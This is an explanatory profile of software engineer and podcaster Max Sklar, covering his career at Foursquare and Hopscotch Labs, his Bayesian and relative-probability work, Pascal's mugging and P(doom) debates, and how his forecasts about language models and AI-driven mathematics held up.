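# Max Sklar and The Local Maximum on AI: Probability, Progress and Risk

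## Who is Max Sklar, and what is The Local Maximum?

Max Sklar is a software engineer who hosts *The Local Maximum*, a podcast and Substack publication on AI, technology and society. He spent about a decade at Foursquare, the company behind an app for finding and rating places, and later co-founded Hopscotch Labs, a start-up whose app talks to people through their headphones as they walk around a city. The podcast began in February 2018 as a show about Bayesian inference, a way of revising probabilities as evidence comes in. From late 2022 it increasingly covered language models, the prospect of machines that match human intellect, and the debate over whether such machines could destroy humanity. Sklar approaches these subjects as an applied statistician who builds consumer products. His published papers are about recommendation systems and probability.

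### Working life

Sklar graduated from Yale with a degree in computer science in May 2006. While there, he also hosted a talk show on the university's radio station. Sklar's *2018 CV* lists his first job as Wireless Generation, an education technology company in Brooklyn, where he built data dashboards and mobile applications from June 2006 to January 2009. He then spent a year at Yodle working on a now-defunct local search application. Before joining Foursquare, he also created Stickymap, which InfoQ's *Max Sklar on Machine Learning at Foursquare* describes as one of the early location-based social sites. From 2010 to 2013, he was an adjunct at New York University (NYU), where he taught data structures, the standard ways of organizing information so that a program can find and change it quickly. He finished a master's degree in information systems there in May 2011, the month he joined Foursquare.

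His best-known work at Foursquare is the score out of ten that the app gave each venue. He built the first version in 2012 on a learning algorithm he wrote himself, a variant of logistic regression. In its standard form, logistic regression multiplies each measurement of a thing by a weight, adds the results to get a number z, and converts z into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training finds the weights that make these probabilities best fit past cases.

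Such a system can infer very little about a café with four ratings. That difficulty seems to have shaped Sklar's later thinking. *Max Sklar, Machine Learning Engineer, Foursquare*, a 2012 speaker's biography from QCon New York, traces his interest in Bayesian methods to the problem of drawing inferences from sparse information and measuring how uncertain they are.

In 2015 he became technical architect of Marsbot, an assistant that recommended places through a conversational interface. In 2017 he developed Foursquare's method for ad attribution, which estimates how well an advertisement gets people into physical shops. This is hard because someone who saw a coffee advertisement and then bought coffee might have bought it anyway, so the model has to compare actual visits with an estimate of those that would have happened without the advertisement. Foursquare launched the product in 2018, and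 Sklar maintained it through that year before moving to the company's innovation lab. The date he left the company is less clear; Podknife (2024), in a listing for an interview with him that January, refers to a "decade-long tenure".

By October 2023, Sklar was using the name Local Maximum Labs for his own projects. The notes to episode 298, in Metacast's *The Local Maximum with Max Sklar*, mention two of them: a programming language for a site called newmap.ai, and a redrafted constitution that he had already covered in three episodes that summer. In June 2024, he told listeners that he would teach data structures at NYU again the following semester.

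Sklar, Alejandro Fragoso and Foursquare co-founder Dennis Crowley founded Hopscotch Labs, also in 2024, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *Dennis Crowley's BeeBot Launches*. The Letter Two's *Foursquare's Founder Revives Audio Vision With BeeBot* (2024) traces their app, BeeBot, to an audio guide from Foursquare that recommended nearby spots through a listener's AirPods. Foursquare dropped the guide during the pandemic, but Crowley never lost interest in the idea. BeeBot was still "coming soon" in Sklar's podcast notes of 1 September 2025. Engadget's *The Foursquare founder's new app is an AI-powered 'DJ' for neighborhood updates* (2025) covered the launch later that year.

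BeeBot switches on when a user puts headphones in and delivers a few short updates a day about friends, places and events nearby. On Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new products, Sklar introduced himself as co-founder and said which parts he was proudest of. One was the geofencing engine. A geofence is an invisible boundary around a place, and BeeBot selects the relevant ones as a person moves and triggers a message when the person crosses one. Another was the use of language models for categorising and tagging, which "more traditional ML" (machine learning) would have done ten years earlier. This is a modest, practical use of language models, and it means that Sklar talks about them as someone who ships products with them.

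Crowley was still working out the product in the summer of 2026. In a talk that July, summarised in the NYU Entrepreneurial Institute's *From Dodgeball to BeeBot* (2026), he said the hardest part was timing, because users quickly lose trust in the app if it interrupts their podcast with something irrelevant. The summary names Crowley as chief executive and does not mention Sklar.

### The show

A local maximum is a point higher than everything around it but not necessarily the highest of all, so anyone standing on it must go down before climbing higher. Engineers run into this problem when an algorithm keeps making small improvements and settles on a mediocre answer. On The Local Maximum's website, Sklar applies the idea to people who have gone as far as one strategy will take them and need a new one, and he offers the podcast as a way to get unstuck.

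In some episodes, Sklar discusses the news with his co-host Aaron Bell, an aerospace systems engineer who has worked on radar and on networks for safety-critical systems in aircraft. In others he covers the news or explains a piece of mathematics alone, and many are interviews with engineers, founders and writers. For a while he added a "probability distribution of the week" to the news. The ChatGPT episode in December 2022 included the Poisson distribution, and the episode on GPT-4 and the bank runs of March 2023 included the exponential distribution. Rumble, a video site that carries many episodes, lists ones on dental software, corporate governance, a public debate on monarchy versus democracy (Sklar argued for democracy), and his own paper about relative probability.

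The audience is hard to measure and may be small. Podbean's *The Local Maximum with Max Sklar* shows 47 followers, and most of the Rumble uploads have fewer than a dozen views, but neither figure includes people who listen through Apple Podcasts or other apps.

ChatGPT changed the show's mix of subjects and introduced terms that the show uses freely. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of writing to predict text; ChatGPT runs on one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though people draw the line in different places. Sklar and Bell discussed the prospect of AGI by the end of the decade in August 2024, in the first of two episodes on the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Sklar's November 2023 episode on the OpenAI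 board's removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, puns on the term in its title, "OpenAI Fails to Align". P(doom) is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Sklar and Bell discussed the underlying question of whether AI threatens humanity in July 2023.

In April 2023 Sklar still signed off by sending listeners to Locals, a subscription community site. The show has since moved to Substack, which now hosts its feed and old episodes. By February 2024 the show was no longer weekly, and gaps of three or four weeks began to appear. Later that year the gaps grew longer, with no episodes between 28 August and 24 October. The next came on 2 December, followed by nine months without an episode. Sklar returned on 1 September 2025 with episode 328, a loose conversation with Bell about how busy people can read books and whether books are still worth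 reading now that AI exists. In his notes, Sklar lists teaching and Hopscotch Labs among the things that had taken up his time, and promises a different approach to scheduling.

That was the 330th episode in the feed, counting extras, and Play Podcasts' *The Local Maximum with Max Sklar* still showed it as the newest in June 2026. Most of the AI episodes fall between December 2022 and December 2024, so Sklar's recorded opinions on AI are mostly about the models of those two years.

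### What guests said about AI

Sklar hosted several guests to discuss AI in 2024. Itamar Friedman, founder of the coding-tool company Codium.ai, discussed the rise of LLMs in July, and On Freund of Wilco discussed the future of software developers two weeks later. Eric Daimler, whose company Conexus applies an abstract branch of mathematics called category theory to databases, made his second appearance in August to discuss the promise and pitfalls of the newest AI. Graham Morehead, an entrepreneur and AI professor, discussed his book *The Shape of Thought* in December. The published notes list the subject of each conversation but none of the arguments, so they are evidence only of Sklar's interests.

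Two interviews from 2023 have full transcripts, and both are about how much control people have over the technology they build. The first is The Local Maximum's *Data Science History with Chris Wiggins and Matthew Jones*, which the podcast directory PodM8 dates to 4 April. Sklar spoke with Wiggins, an applied mathematician and chief data scientist at the *New York Times*, and Jones, a historian, about their book *How Data Happened*. Both are professors at Columbia University. They argue that the tools of data science came out of particular people's projects and could have developed differently.

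Wiggins's example was the word "regression". The Victorian statistician Francis Galton, who also coined "eugenics", worried about the decline of great families and used height as a stand-in for greatness. He plotted children's heights against the average height of their parents and fitted a straight line. He found that very tall parents had children somewhat shorter than themselves, closer to the middle of the population, and called this regression. People kept using the technique after that worry faded. Sklar, who had built a product on a form of regression, admitted he had never thought about where the name came from.

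They then discussed corporate AI ethics. Wiggins said that interest surged from about 2016 and largely collapsed around 2021, and that a company's stated principles change nothing unless they connect to how it works. Sklar asked whether the surge had done any good. Wiggins replied that nobody can observe what would have happened if companies had ignored ethics, but that academic research on fairness had clearly flourished. Sklar said he had become suspicious of a start-up that pitched him by explaining how ethical it was before explaining what it did.

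Near the end, Sklar brought up AI doom. He had been "very skeptical" in a recent episode on the subject. Listeners had replied that many smart people were worried and that he should keep reading. Wiggins sided with Sklar. He preferred to look at harm happening now, such as algorithms deepening inequality, and suggested that very successful people may fixate on "Terminator" scenarios because nothing else threatens them. Jones added that anyone who says a technology can go only one way is probably selling something.

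Wiggins's answer is a reason to attend to present harms. It does little to settle how likely a future catastrophe is, since a danger can be real whatever the motives of the people who warn of it, and a society can work on two problems at once. If technology has no fixed course, as Jones remarked, then neither doom nor a good outcome is inevitable, and people who want to slow or redirect AI could cite the remark too. Sklar did not press either guest on this. The interview had reached its thirty minutes, and he moved to closing thoughts.

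The Local Maximum's *Meganets with David Auerbach* followed on 12 June 2023. Auerbach, a writer and former engineer at Microsoft and Google, uses "meganet" for a network so large and fast that its builders can no longer control it. He says its three ingredients are volume, velocity and virality. Hundreds of millions of people act on the system, the algorithm adjusts to what they do, and people react to the adjusted algorithm. This loop runs faster than any company can follow. Auerbach compares a meganet to an economy or the weather, which people can influence but not direct. He counts AI systems among the meganets because the data that shapes them comes from masses of people rather than from the programmers.

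Auerbach's main evidence was Facebook's conduct around the 2020 American election. He recalled that the company banned all political advertising before the vote and capped how many people a user could forward a link to. He overstated the ban, since Facebook blocked only new political advertisements in the last week of the campaign and paused the rest after the polls closed. Auerbach argued that a firm able to tell accurate content from misleading content would not need such crude measures, so the problem was that Facebook couldn't do this, not that it was unwilling or driven by profit. This inference is plausible but not conclusive. Auerbach noted later in the conversation that the blunt measures spared Facebook accusations of bias, and even a company with excellent filters would have good reason to choose them for that.

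Sklar called the case convincing in his introduction. It answered a question that had bothered him since 2018, the show's first year, when Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that AI would solve online abuse and misinformation within five to ten years. Sklar said he had doubted this but couldn't put his reasons into words. The predicted range was 2023 to 2028, so the prediction had not yet failed when the two men discussed it. Auerbach's explanation was that a filter that learns from users becomes part of the loop it is supposed to control. Sklar gave the example of a platform that bans people for being "toxic". Anyone with an enemy then has a reason to report that person as toxic, and the word's meaning broadens.

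Auerbach also doubted the filters themselves. He argued that chatbots have no conception of true and false, since they only generate text by probability, and that this was why they had begun to invent court cases. Sklar had similarly told Wiggins in April that a news item has to be debated and that no AI, "at least today", could rule on whether it was true. Both were talking about the systems of early 2023. Auerbach's reason is weaker than his example, because we can't tell from how a model produces text what it had to learn to predict that text well.

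They leaned towards different remedies. Auerbach wanted platforms to stop rating content and show people a more varied mix, so that the feedback loops would counteract each other. Sklar was more inclined to leave users alone. At Foursquare he had seen people use a product in ways nobody planned, and he said they sometimes organise themselves and solve problems the company isn't working on. But he also knew that users could abuse that freedom. During the cryptocurrency boom of 2017, he and his colleagues had a game that paid out virtual coins, and everyone was telling them to turn the coins into a real currency. Some players were already cheating, and Sklar said cheating would have "become an industry" if the coins had been worth money. He was glad they hadn't pursued the idea.

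## What is his Bayesian approach, and how does it bear on AI forecasts?

In episode 1 of The Local Maximum, Sklar and Bell applied Bayes's rule, the formula behind Bayesian inference, to the false missile alert in Hawaii, medical diagnosis, conspiracy theories, theology and politics, according to the show notes. Mailing list subscribers also get a cheat-sheet for solving small Bayesian problems with a table. Sklar has no known published calculation that applies the rule to AI, so its bearing on AI forecasts has to be inferred from his general work on probability and from one puzzle about tiny chances of enormous disasters.

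### Bayes's rule in odds form

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a claim with a 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99. The prior is the probability a person gives the claim before counting the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule combines them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

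Suppose, to use an example that is not Sklar's, that a forecaster gives a claim about AI a 1% chance, and then something happens that is four times as probable if the claim is true. The odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, or about 3.9%. A second forecaster who started at 50% and accepts the same likelihood ratio ends at odds of 4:1, or 80%. The two agree on the strength of the evidence but are still 76 points apart. The first forecaster would need four independent pieces of evidence this strong to think the claim more likely than not, since three bring the odds only to 64:99.

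People also disagree about the likelihood ratio. When a chatbot declines a dangerous request, one person takes this as a sign that future systems will be safe. Another expects the same behaviour from a system that will become dangerous once it is more capable. If both theories predict the behaviour equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the observation shouldn't change anyone's view of which theory is more likely.

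### Relative probability

Sklar (2022), in *Relative Probability on Finite Outcome Spaces*, proposes treating probability as a comparison between outcomes instead of an absolute number for each. The standard theory, which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set out in 1933, gives every event a number between 0 and 1. It defines the probability of A given B as the probability of both divided by the probability of B. If B has probability zero, this is 0/0 and has no value. Sklar borrows the example of a random point on the Earth. If the point is on the equator, the chance that it is in the eastern hemisphere is surely one half. But the equator has no area, so a random point has probability zero of being on it and the formula gives no answer.

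Sklar starts instead from P(h₁, h₂), the probability of outcome h₁ relative to outcome h₂. This can be any number from zero to infinity, or a "wildcard" that marks the comparison as indeterminate. It has to obey three axioms:

- Identity: P(h, h) = 1. An outcome is exactly as likely as itself.
- Inverse: P(h₁, h₂) = 1/P(h₂, h₁). If rain is twice as likely as snow, snow is half as likely as rain.
- Composition: P(h₁, h₃) = P(h₁, h₂) × P(h₂, h₃), whenever the product has a definite value.

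The most important axiom is composition, which requires relative probabilities to multiply. If rain is twice as likely as snow, and snow is three times as likely as hail, then rain must be six times as likely as hail. Without this axiom, Sklar writes, the numbers would have no rhyme or reason, and he adds in a footnote: "Many of our political and economic forecasts come in this form."

Bayesian inference gets simpler in this notation. The usual formula for one hypothesis includes the overall probability of the data, which can be hard to work out. When Sklar divides one hypothesis's posterior probability by another's, that term cancels:

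P(h₁, h₂ | D) = P_D(h₁, h₂) × P(h₁, h₂)

D is the data and P_D is the likelihood ratio. This is the odds form again, except that h₂ can be any rival hypothesis, not just the negation of h₁.

Sklar works through an example in which someone sends one of K possible messages several times over a noisy channel. Each copy gets through with probability p, and otherwise the receiver sees one of the K messages at random. If all the messages were equally likely beforehand, the probability of message h₁ relative to message h₂ is (1 + pK/(1 − p)) to the power c₁ − c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the number of times each one arrived. With ten possible messages and p at one half, the figure in brackets is 11. A message that arrived three times is then 11², or 121, times as likely to be the real one as a message that arrived once, regardless of what else arrived.

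His main argument for the framework is about limits. Take three outcomes a, b and c with probabilities 1 − ε, ⅔ε and ⅓ε, and let ε shrink to zero:

| ε | a | b | c | b relative to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 0 (the limit) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 in the standard theory, 2 in Sklar's |

Outcome b stays twice as likely as c as both probabilities shrink toward zero. In the standard theory that ratio is lost at the limit, where both probabilities are zero. Sklar keeps it, and he proves that for finite sets of outcomes where every pair is comparable, any limit of such functions also obeys the three axioms. Keeping the ratio makes it possible to calculate the probability of b given that a did not happen. The standard theory gives 0/0, which is undefined, while the ratio gives b a probability of 1/(1 + ½), or ⅔, and c a probability of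 ⅓.

Cromwell's rule is never to give a possibility a prior of exactly zero, because no evidence can then raise it. Sklar shows that his approach has the same problem. If h₁ is impossible relative to h₂, no finite likelihood ratio can change that, and an infinite one favoring h₁ only makes the two permanently incomparable. He compares this to a machine learning model that fills up with "not a number" errors. A person who gives an AI catastrophe a probability of exactly zero or one makes the same mistake, though this application is not Sklar's.

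None of this is a breakthrough, and Sklar doesn't present it as one. He credits earlier work on relative probability, and in The Local Maximum's *Episode 263* he told Bell that the paper had "no great theorem, no great result". He also hasn't solved the equator problem yet, because the Earth's surface has infinitely many points and he deals only with finite sets, leaving infinite ones for later. AI forecasts hardly need the result on limits, because ordinary probability can already compare small chances that are above zero, such as one in a million and one in two million.

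The habit of comparing probabilities is more useful to forecasters than the theorem. Bell asked whether relative probability could improve his predictions on Metaculus, a site where people post probabilities for future events. Sklar, thinking aloud, said it might. Someone who can't put a number on one event may still be able to judge it twice as likely as a related one. He called the result a possible "leveraged bet", because a bet on one event could then extend to all the others the forecaster had compared with it. But if the first estimate is three times too high, so is every estimate derived from it. The forecaster also still needs at least one absolute probability, which past results can supply for elections but not for AGI, since it has no precedent.

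### Where the prior comes from

Sklar discussed that problem in *Episode 267* of The Local Maximum, an early 2023 interview with the mathematician Aubrey Clayton about his book *Bernoulli's Fallacy*. Clayton blames the standard statistics of experimental science for much of its replication crisis, in which other researchers repeat published experiments and don't get the same results. These methods measure how probable the data would be if a hypothesis were true but leave out how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with. Clayton traces the error to Jacob Bernoulli, one of the founders of probability theory, who thought observations could reveal an unknown quantity without prior knowledge.

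Clayton's main example was Sally Clark, a mother whose two children died in infancy a few years apart. At her trial for murder, the jury heard that the chance of two such deaths in an innocent family was 1 in 73 million, and convicted her. The jury needed the probability that she was innocent given that two children had died. A mother murdering both her children is also extremely rare. If, purely for illustration, it were ten times rarer than two innocent deaths, at 1 in 730 million, the odds would be 10 to 1 in favour of innocence. Both explanations are very unlikely, and only the ratio between them matters, as with b and c in Sklar's paper. Sklar asked whether the figure also wrongly treated the two deaths as independent, and Clayton said the argument had contained many mistakes.

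They also discussed a lottery winner. A ticket buyer has a minute chance of winning, but nobody would conclude from a win that the winner hadn't bought a ticket, because the chance without one is zero. An observation can be very improbable under a hypothesis and still support it, if the observation is even less probable under every alternative.

Sklar pressed Clayton on whether priors matter much in practice, since with enough data people who start from different priors often reach similar conclusions. Clayton agreed that they often do, but said that most real problems come with some data and not enough to settle the question. Sklar added that two hypotheses can be so alike that even a lot of data won't separate them. Both points apply to AI catastrophe. There are no past cases to count, and, as with the polite chatbot, optimists and pessimists may expect much the same behaviour from today's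 systems, so their forecasts depend heavily on their priors.

Clayton had explained that the standard methods give the same numbers as Bayesian ones in the special case where every hypothesis has the same prior. Sklar suggested that the fallacy was therefore to use this "uniform" prior without admitting it, and that people should instead state their prior and justify it. Clayton said that was exactly right. Sklar connected this to his own trade, where engineers often train a model by searching for whatever makes the data most probable. Clayton agreed that this amounts to an unstated uniform prior, which may be reasonable in some settings and not in others. When Clayton ended by urging people to be more Bayesian, Sklar gave the idea his "wholehearted endorsement".

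A defender of the standard methods would object that they have a different purpose. A significance test limits how often a researcher will raise a false alarm over many experiments, without requiring a prior. That is an advantage in a field with many experiments, but it doesn't help much with an event that could happen only once, so AI forecasters can't avoid priors even if laboratory scientists sometimes can.

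Sklar had also interviewed Andrew Gelman, a Columbia statistician known for his work on Bayesian methods. Play Podcasts dates that episode, "Andrew Gelman, Statistical Insights", to 30 November 2021. The listing has no summary, so it doesn't show what Sklar learned from him.

### Pascal's mugging

Small priors are hard to handle when the stakes are huge. Many people decide which risks deserve attention by expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 billion chance that some choice will lead to 10¹⁵ (a million billion) deaths. The expected loss is 10⁻¹⁰ × 10¹⁵, or 100,000 lives. By this measure, preventing that outcome matters more than saving 99,000 people from certain death.

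This is Pascal's mugging. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, traces it to a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. In Yudkowsky's version, a mugger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if the victim refuses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rewrote the story with the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal as the victim. Johnson (2023), in *Re*, quotes a summary in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return double the money tomorrow. Pascal doubts him. The mugger points out that a 2,000-fold return would make the deal worthwhile even if there were only a 1 in 1,000 chance that he was honest. Pascal replies that such a large payment is even less likely, and the mugger keeps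 raising his offer.

Pascal's reply is a partial answer. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Gwern defends a prior that shrinks in proportion to the size of the claim. If the chance that a stranger can and will kill N people is 0.001/N, then for 10¹⁵ people it is 10⁻¹⁸, and the expected loss is a thousandth of a life. If the mugger adds another ten zeros, the expected loss stays the same. The probability has to fall at least this fast. If it fell only with the square root of N, a mugger could still win by naming a bigger number.

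This reply makes true warnings very hard to believe. Someone who starts at 10⁻¹⁸ needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10¹⁸ to reach even odds. That seems right for a man in an alley with no evidence, but much too strict for a danger with a mechanism that people can examine. Sklar touched on a related problem in the relative probability episode, when he explained the normal distribution, or bell curve, which gives a value ten standard deviations from the average a chance of less than 1 in 10²². He advised asking first whether "a real oddball pitch" could turn up, because a model built on this curve will practically rule it out in advance.

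Another solution is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. But the same danger can fall above or below the cut-off depending on how people describe it. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* gives the example of a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe per century, which is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, prefer to keep small probabilities in the calculation and add the possibilities it leaves out. Paying the mugger might bring an enormous reward, but so might keeping the money, for some equally far-fetched reason that nobody has mentioned. Many such possibilities could cancel each other out. They would not cancel out for AI if there are specific reasons to expect disaster from building it and no equally good reasons to expect one from holding back.

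People who warn about AI can answer more directly that their probabilities aren't tiny. Emad Mostaque, the former head of the image-generation company Stability AI, gives a P(doom) of 50% in Shapira's *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a safety researcher known as davidad, had come down to 5% by July 2026. Five per cent of the 8 billion people now alive is 400 million, so the argument doesn't need astronomical numbers. Speyer remarks in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* that probabilities can get quite low before this kind of problem begins. Mostaque's and Dalrymple's figures are personal judgements and may be far too high, but a critic who thinks so has to argue about the probability rather than just call the argument a mugging.

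The puzzle does return for individuals. A donor might think that one gift lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, count 10¹⁵ possible future people, and again calculate that the gift saves 100,000 lives in expectation. The tiny number here is the gift's effect on the risk, so the puzzle can arise even if the risk itself is 50%.

Sklar was suspicious of this kind of reasoning well before ChatGPT. In December 2019, after climate protesters held up the Yale–Harvard football game for almost an hour, he compared activists' arguments to Pascal's wager, the older argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet. The notes to The Local Maximum's *Ep. 96* (2019) mention how the wager "can be abused". He discussed the mugging alongside AI in episode 268, "Pascal's Mugging, Doomsday Clocks, and the AGI Debate", which The Local Maximum released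 on 7 March 2023. It isn't clear from the title whether he thought AI warnings were a mugging or thought the comparison unfair. The first seems more likely, because in the interview with Wiggins and Jones four weeks later he said he had been "very skeptical" in a recent episode about AI doom, which may well have been this one.

Other critics still use the comparison. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, the writer Cory Doctorow, posting as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), says he doesn't think current techniques will lead to intelligence and that worrying about it is at best a distraction. He disagrees with someone like Mostaque about the probability much more than about the multiplication.

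### Has Sklar given a P(doom)?

No P(doom) or explicit Bayesian calculation about AI from Sklar has turned up, though he may have given a number aloud. In July 2023 he and Bell discussed Yudkowsky's arguments in episode 288 of The Local Maximum and, according to the show notes, ended with "some predictions on the subject". Without a number, his scepticism is hard to quantify. A person might say "very skeptical" about a 10% chance of catastrophe or about a 0.01% chance. Under Bayes's rule, the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise the first probability to about 31% and the second to about 0.04%.

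## What has he said about language models and the pace of AI progress?

Sklar's predictions about AI's capabilities are easier to check than his scepticism about doom. In August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, he spent most of an episode on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, and couldn't decide whether it was intelligent. By December 2023 he expected AI to solve mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve, but he thought it might take twenty years. The first well-known results came less than three years later.

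### GPT-3 and what a language model has to know

In *AI Breakthrough & Understanding “Understanding”*, Sklar described a language model as a system that tells more likely text from less likely text. He had built a small one for the podcast's fourth episode to crack a cipher from Bell in which each letter stood for another. His program tried many substitutions and kept those that made the message look more like English. He thought he had used a bigram model, which is based on how often one letter follows another. Wrong guesses tend to score badly because they produce pairs like "qz", which are much rarer in English than pairs like "th".

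GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Sklar asked what such a model must learn to become really good at predicting text. A dictionary is enough to reject words that don't exist, and a grasp of grammar is enough to reject jumbled sentences. But he argued that a model has to understand the world to predict that someone who looks out of a window is more likely to see a building than an idea.

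This is a good answer to Auerbach's later complaint that chatbots only generate text by probability, but it doesn't prove that GPT-3 understood the world. A model could pass the window test just by learning that "saw" and "building" often appear together. Sklar asked whether GPT-3 was "a parlor trick" or real intelligence, and said it was hard to tell.

Sklar also tried a GPT-3 website that simplifies text, entering his explanation of the podcast's name. The output was longer than his original. It explained what a local maximum is, compared it to having the best job in a small town when the next town might offer a better one, and broke off mid-sentence. Sklar liked the analogy but suspected that it came from a database, then wondered whether that mattered, since people may keep a stock of analogies too. The episode's written highlights attribute to him the view that AI can't replace the human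 brain, but he doesn't say this in the transcript.

His business forecasts were mixed. He doubted that lawyers and writers would use GPT-3 much, and he wasn't sure that editing a machine's first draft would work. By December 2023 he was telling listeners that people were "getting addicted to ChatGPT". He was more accurate about the value of a general model. At Foursquare he had built separate models for jobs such as detecting the sentiment of a review, and he expected that a single model anyone could use for many tasks would save time and money across the economy.

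He was less convincing on data. Sklar had long resisted the slogan, popular around 2010, that the biggest dataset wins, and wanted algorithms that could learn more from less data. He felt vindicated when OpenAI's researchers remarked that people can learn most language tasks from a few examples. But GPT-3 was better evidence for the slogan than against it, since its ability to pick up a task from a few examples came largely from OpenAI making it over a hundred times bigger than GPT-2 and training it on an enormous amount of text.

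### Predictions from 2021 to early 2024

In *Predictions Panel on Decentralization, Language Models, and Post-COVID*, recorded in spring 2021, Sklar predicted that Google would use language models to police people's wording and warn them before they sent a politically incorrect email. He thought companies would call this AI when they were really adding their own social theories on top. Google announced suggestions for more inclusive wording in Google Docs that May and released the feature the next year, but writers could ignore the suggestions. So he was partly right, though he may have been reacting to news as much as forecasting it. He also worried that automatic suggestions would make everyone's emails sound as if one person had written them.

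The panel also looked back at old predictions. Sklar admitted that he had wrongly predicted both of Donald Trump's presidential elections. He complained that technology executives keep promising things "in three years", as with Amazon's delivery drones, and said that decentralised systems take far longer to arrive than people realise. Expecting slow progress was reasonable for drones and power grids, but his similar expectation for AI and mathematics proved less accurate.

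Later in 2021 he covered OpenAI's demonstration of a tool that turned plain-English instructions into code. In his note for episode 187, Sklar asks where this would be useful but gives no answer. Five years later, such tools were useful for much of professional programming. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution*, reported that engineers at major technology companies said they had stopped writing code.

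Sklar's comments on ChatGPT and GPT-4 are documented mostly in show notes. According to The Local Maximum, he and Bell asked ChatGPT for an amusing episode title in December 2022 and used the result, "AI's Got Chat", while admitting that it didn't quite make sense. Their New Year episode included short, medium and long-term predictions about generative AI and self-driving cars, but the notes don't list them. The March 2023 episode, "Exciting and Terrifying", covered both GPT-4 and the run on Silicon Valley Bank, so its title isn't clear evidence of his view of GPT-4.

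"AI Intensified" came out in February 2024. Metacast's notes mention AI video, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and Google's "misstep" with images in its Gemini model. Google had tuned Gemini to show a diverse range of people, and it did so even in historical scenes where that was plainly wrong. This is a better example of his 2021 complaint about social theories on top of AI than the wording suggestions in Google Docs. The notes end with the question of whether AI will replace us, again without his answer.

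### Q* and the twenty-year forecast

Sklar made his most detailed forecast on record on 6 December 2023, in *Spotify Shrinks, OpenAI Returns, and Household Robots Emerge*. During the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal, a rumour had spread that OpenAI had a model called Q* that was close to AGI. Sklar said that Q* was "hardly Artificial General Intelligence". Based on an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he believed it was a model for mathematics and connected it with automated deduction, which he had studied at NYU.

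An automated prover starts from axioms and applies rules of logic until it reaches the statement it is trying to prove. A computer can check every step, but there are often too many possible routes to try them all. With ten choices at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty steps. Sklar said that algorithms and random search are therefore limited, and that the hardest proofs take creativity, planning and intuition. He expected language models to be "great collaborators" in this work. For instance, a model could suggest promising steps and leave the prover to check them.

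He was right about Q*. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the project had become "Strawberry", and in September OpenAI released a model with that code name as o1. It was not AGI, but it was trained to reason at length before answering, and later models used the same approach to become much better at mathematics. Sklar quoted the AI researcher Pedro Domingos, who saw Q* as more hype about less and less. Sklar added that OpenAI had built incredible technology, so his own remark has held up better than Domingos's.

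Sklar said that some hard problems have no solution, but that AI would solve others that people can't. He expected "a string of them", probably very soon, but added that "very soon in mathematics is 20 years". He thought most of the solutions would have no practical use for quite a while.

The first good test came 29 months later. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a square grid give about two such pairs per point. Erdős knew of arrangements that did slightly better and conjectured that none could do much better. In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The model found the answer and people checked it, so "collaborator" is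 too weak a word for it.

In November 2026 AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and which Sklar had picked as his example of a real breakthrough. If he meant that such results would arrive within twenty years, he was right, with seventeen years remaining, but if he meant that they would take about twenty years, his estimate was far too long. He reasoned that mathematics moves slowly, since work from a century ago still counts as advanced and high school students learn mathematics that is hundreds of years old. That describes how long people take to discover and absorb mathematics, but it was a poor guide to how quickly a machine would find new proofs.

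Other parts of the forecast are hard to test. He didn't say how many solutions count as a string. And no one can show that people could never have solved these problems, only that one had gone unsolved for 80 years and the other for 167.

### Would a proof break encryption?

Sklar wondered aloud what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be good for. He hoped it wouldn't break encryption, and said he wished he knew more about this. The worry is natural because the hypothesis is about prime numbers, and RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on them. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but no known method lets an ordinary computer quickly recover them from the product.

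The hypothesis concerns how regularly primes are spread among the other numbers. If it is true, a standard formula gives the number of primes below 10²⁰, which is about 2.2 quintillion, with an error of less than 19 billion. Knowing that count doesn't help an attacker find the two primes inside a particular key. An attacker also never needed a proof, because anyone with a fast factoring method that relied on the hypothesis could have assumed it was true and run the method. It would have worked just as well before November 2026 as after.

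He was right to connect AI mathematics with encryption, though. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. In December 2026 The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

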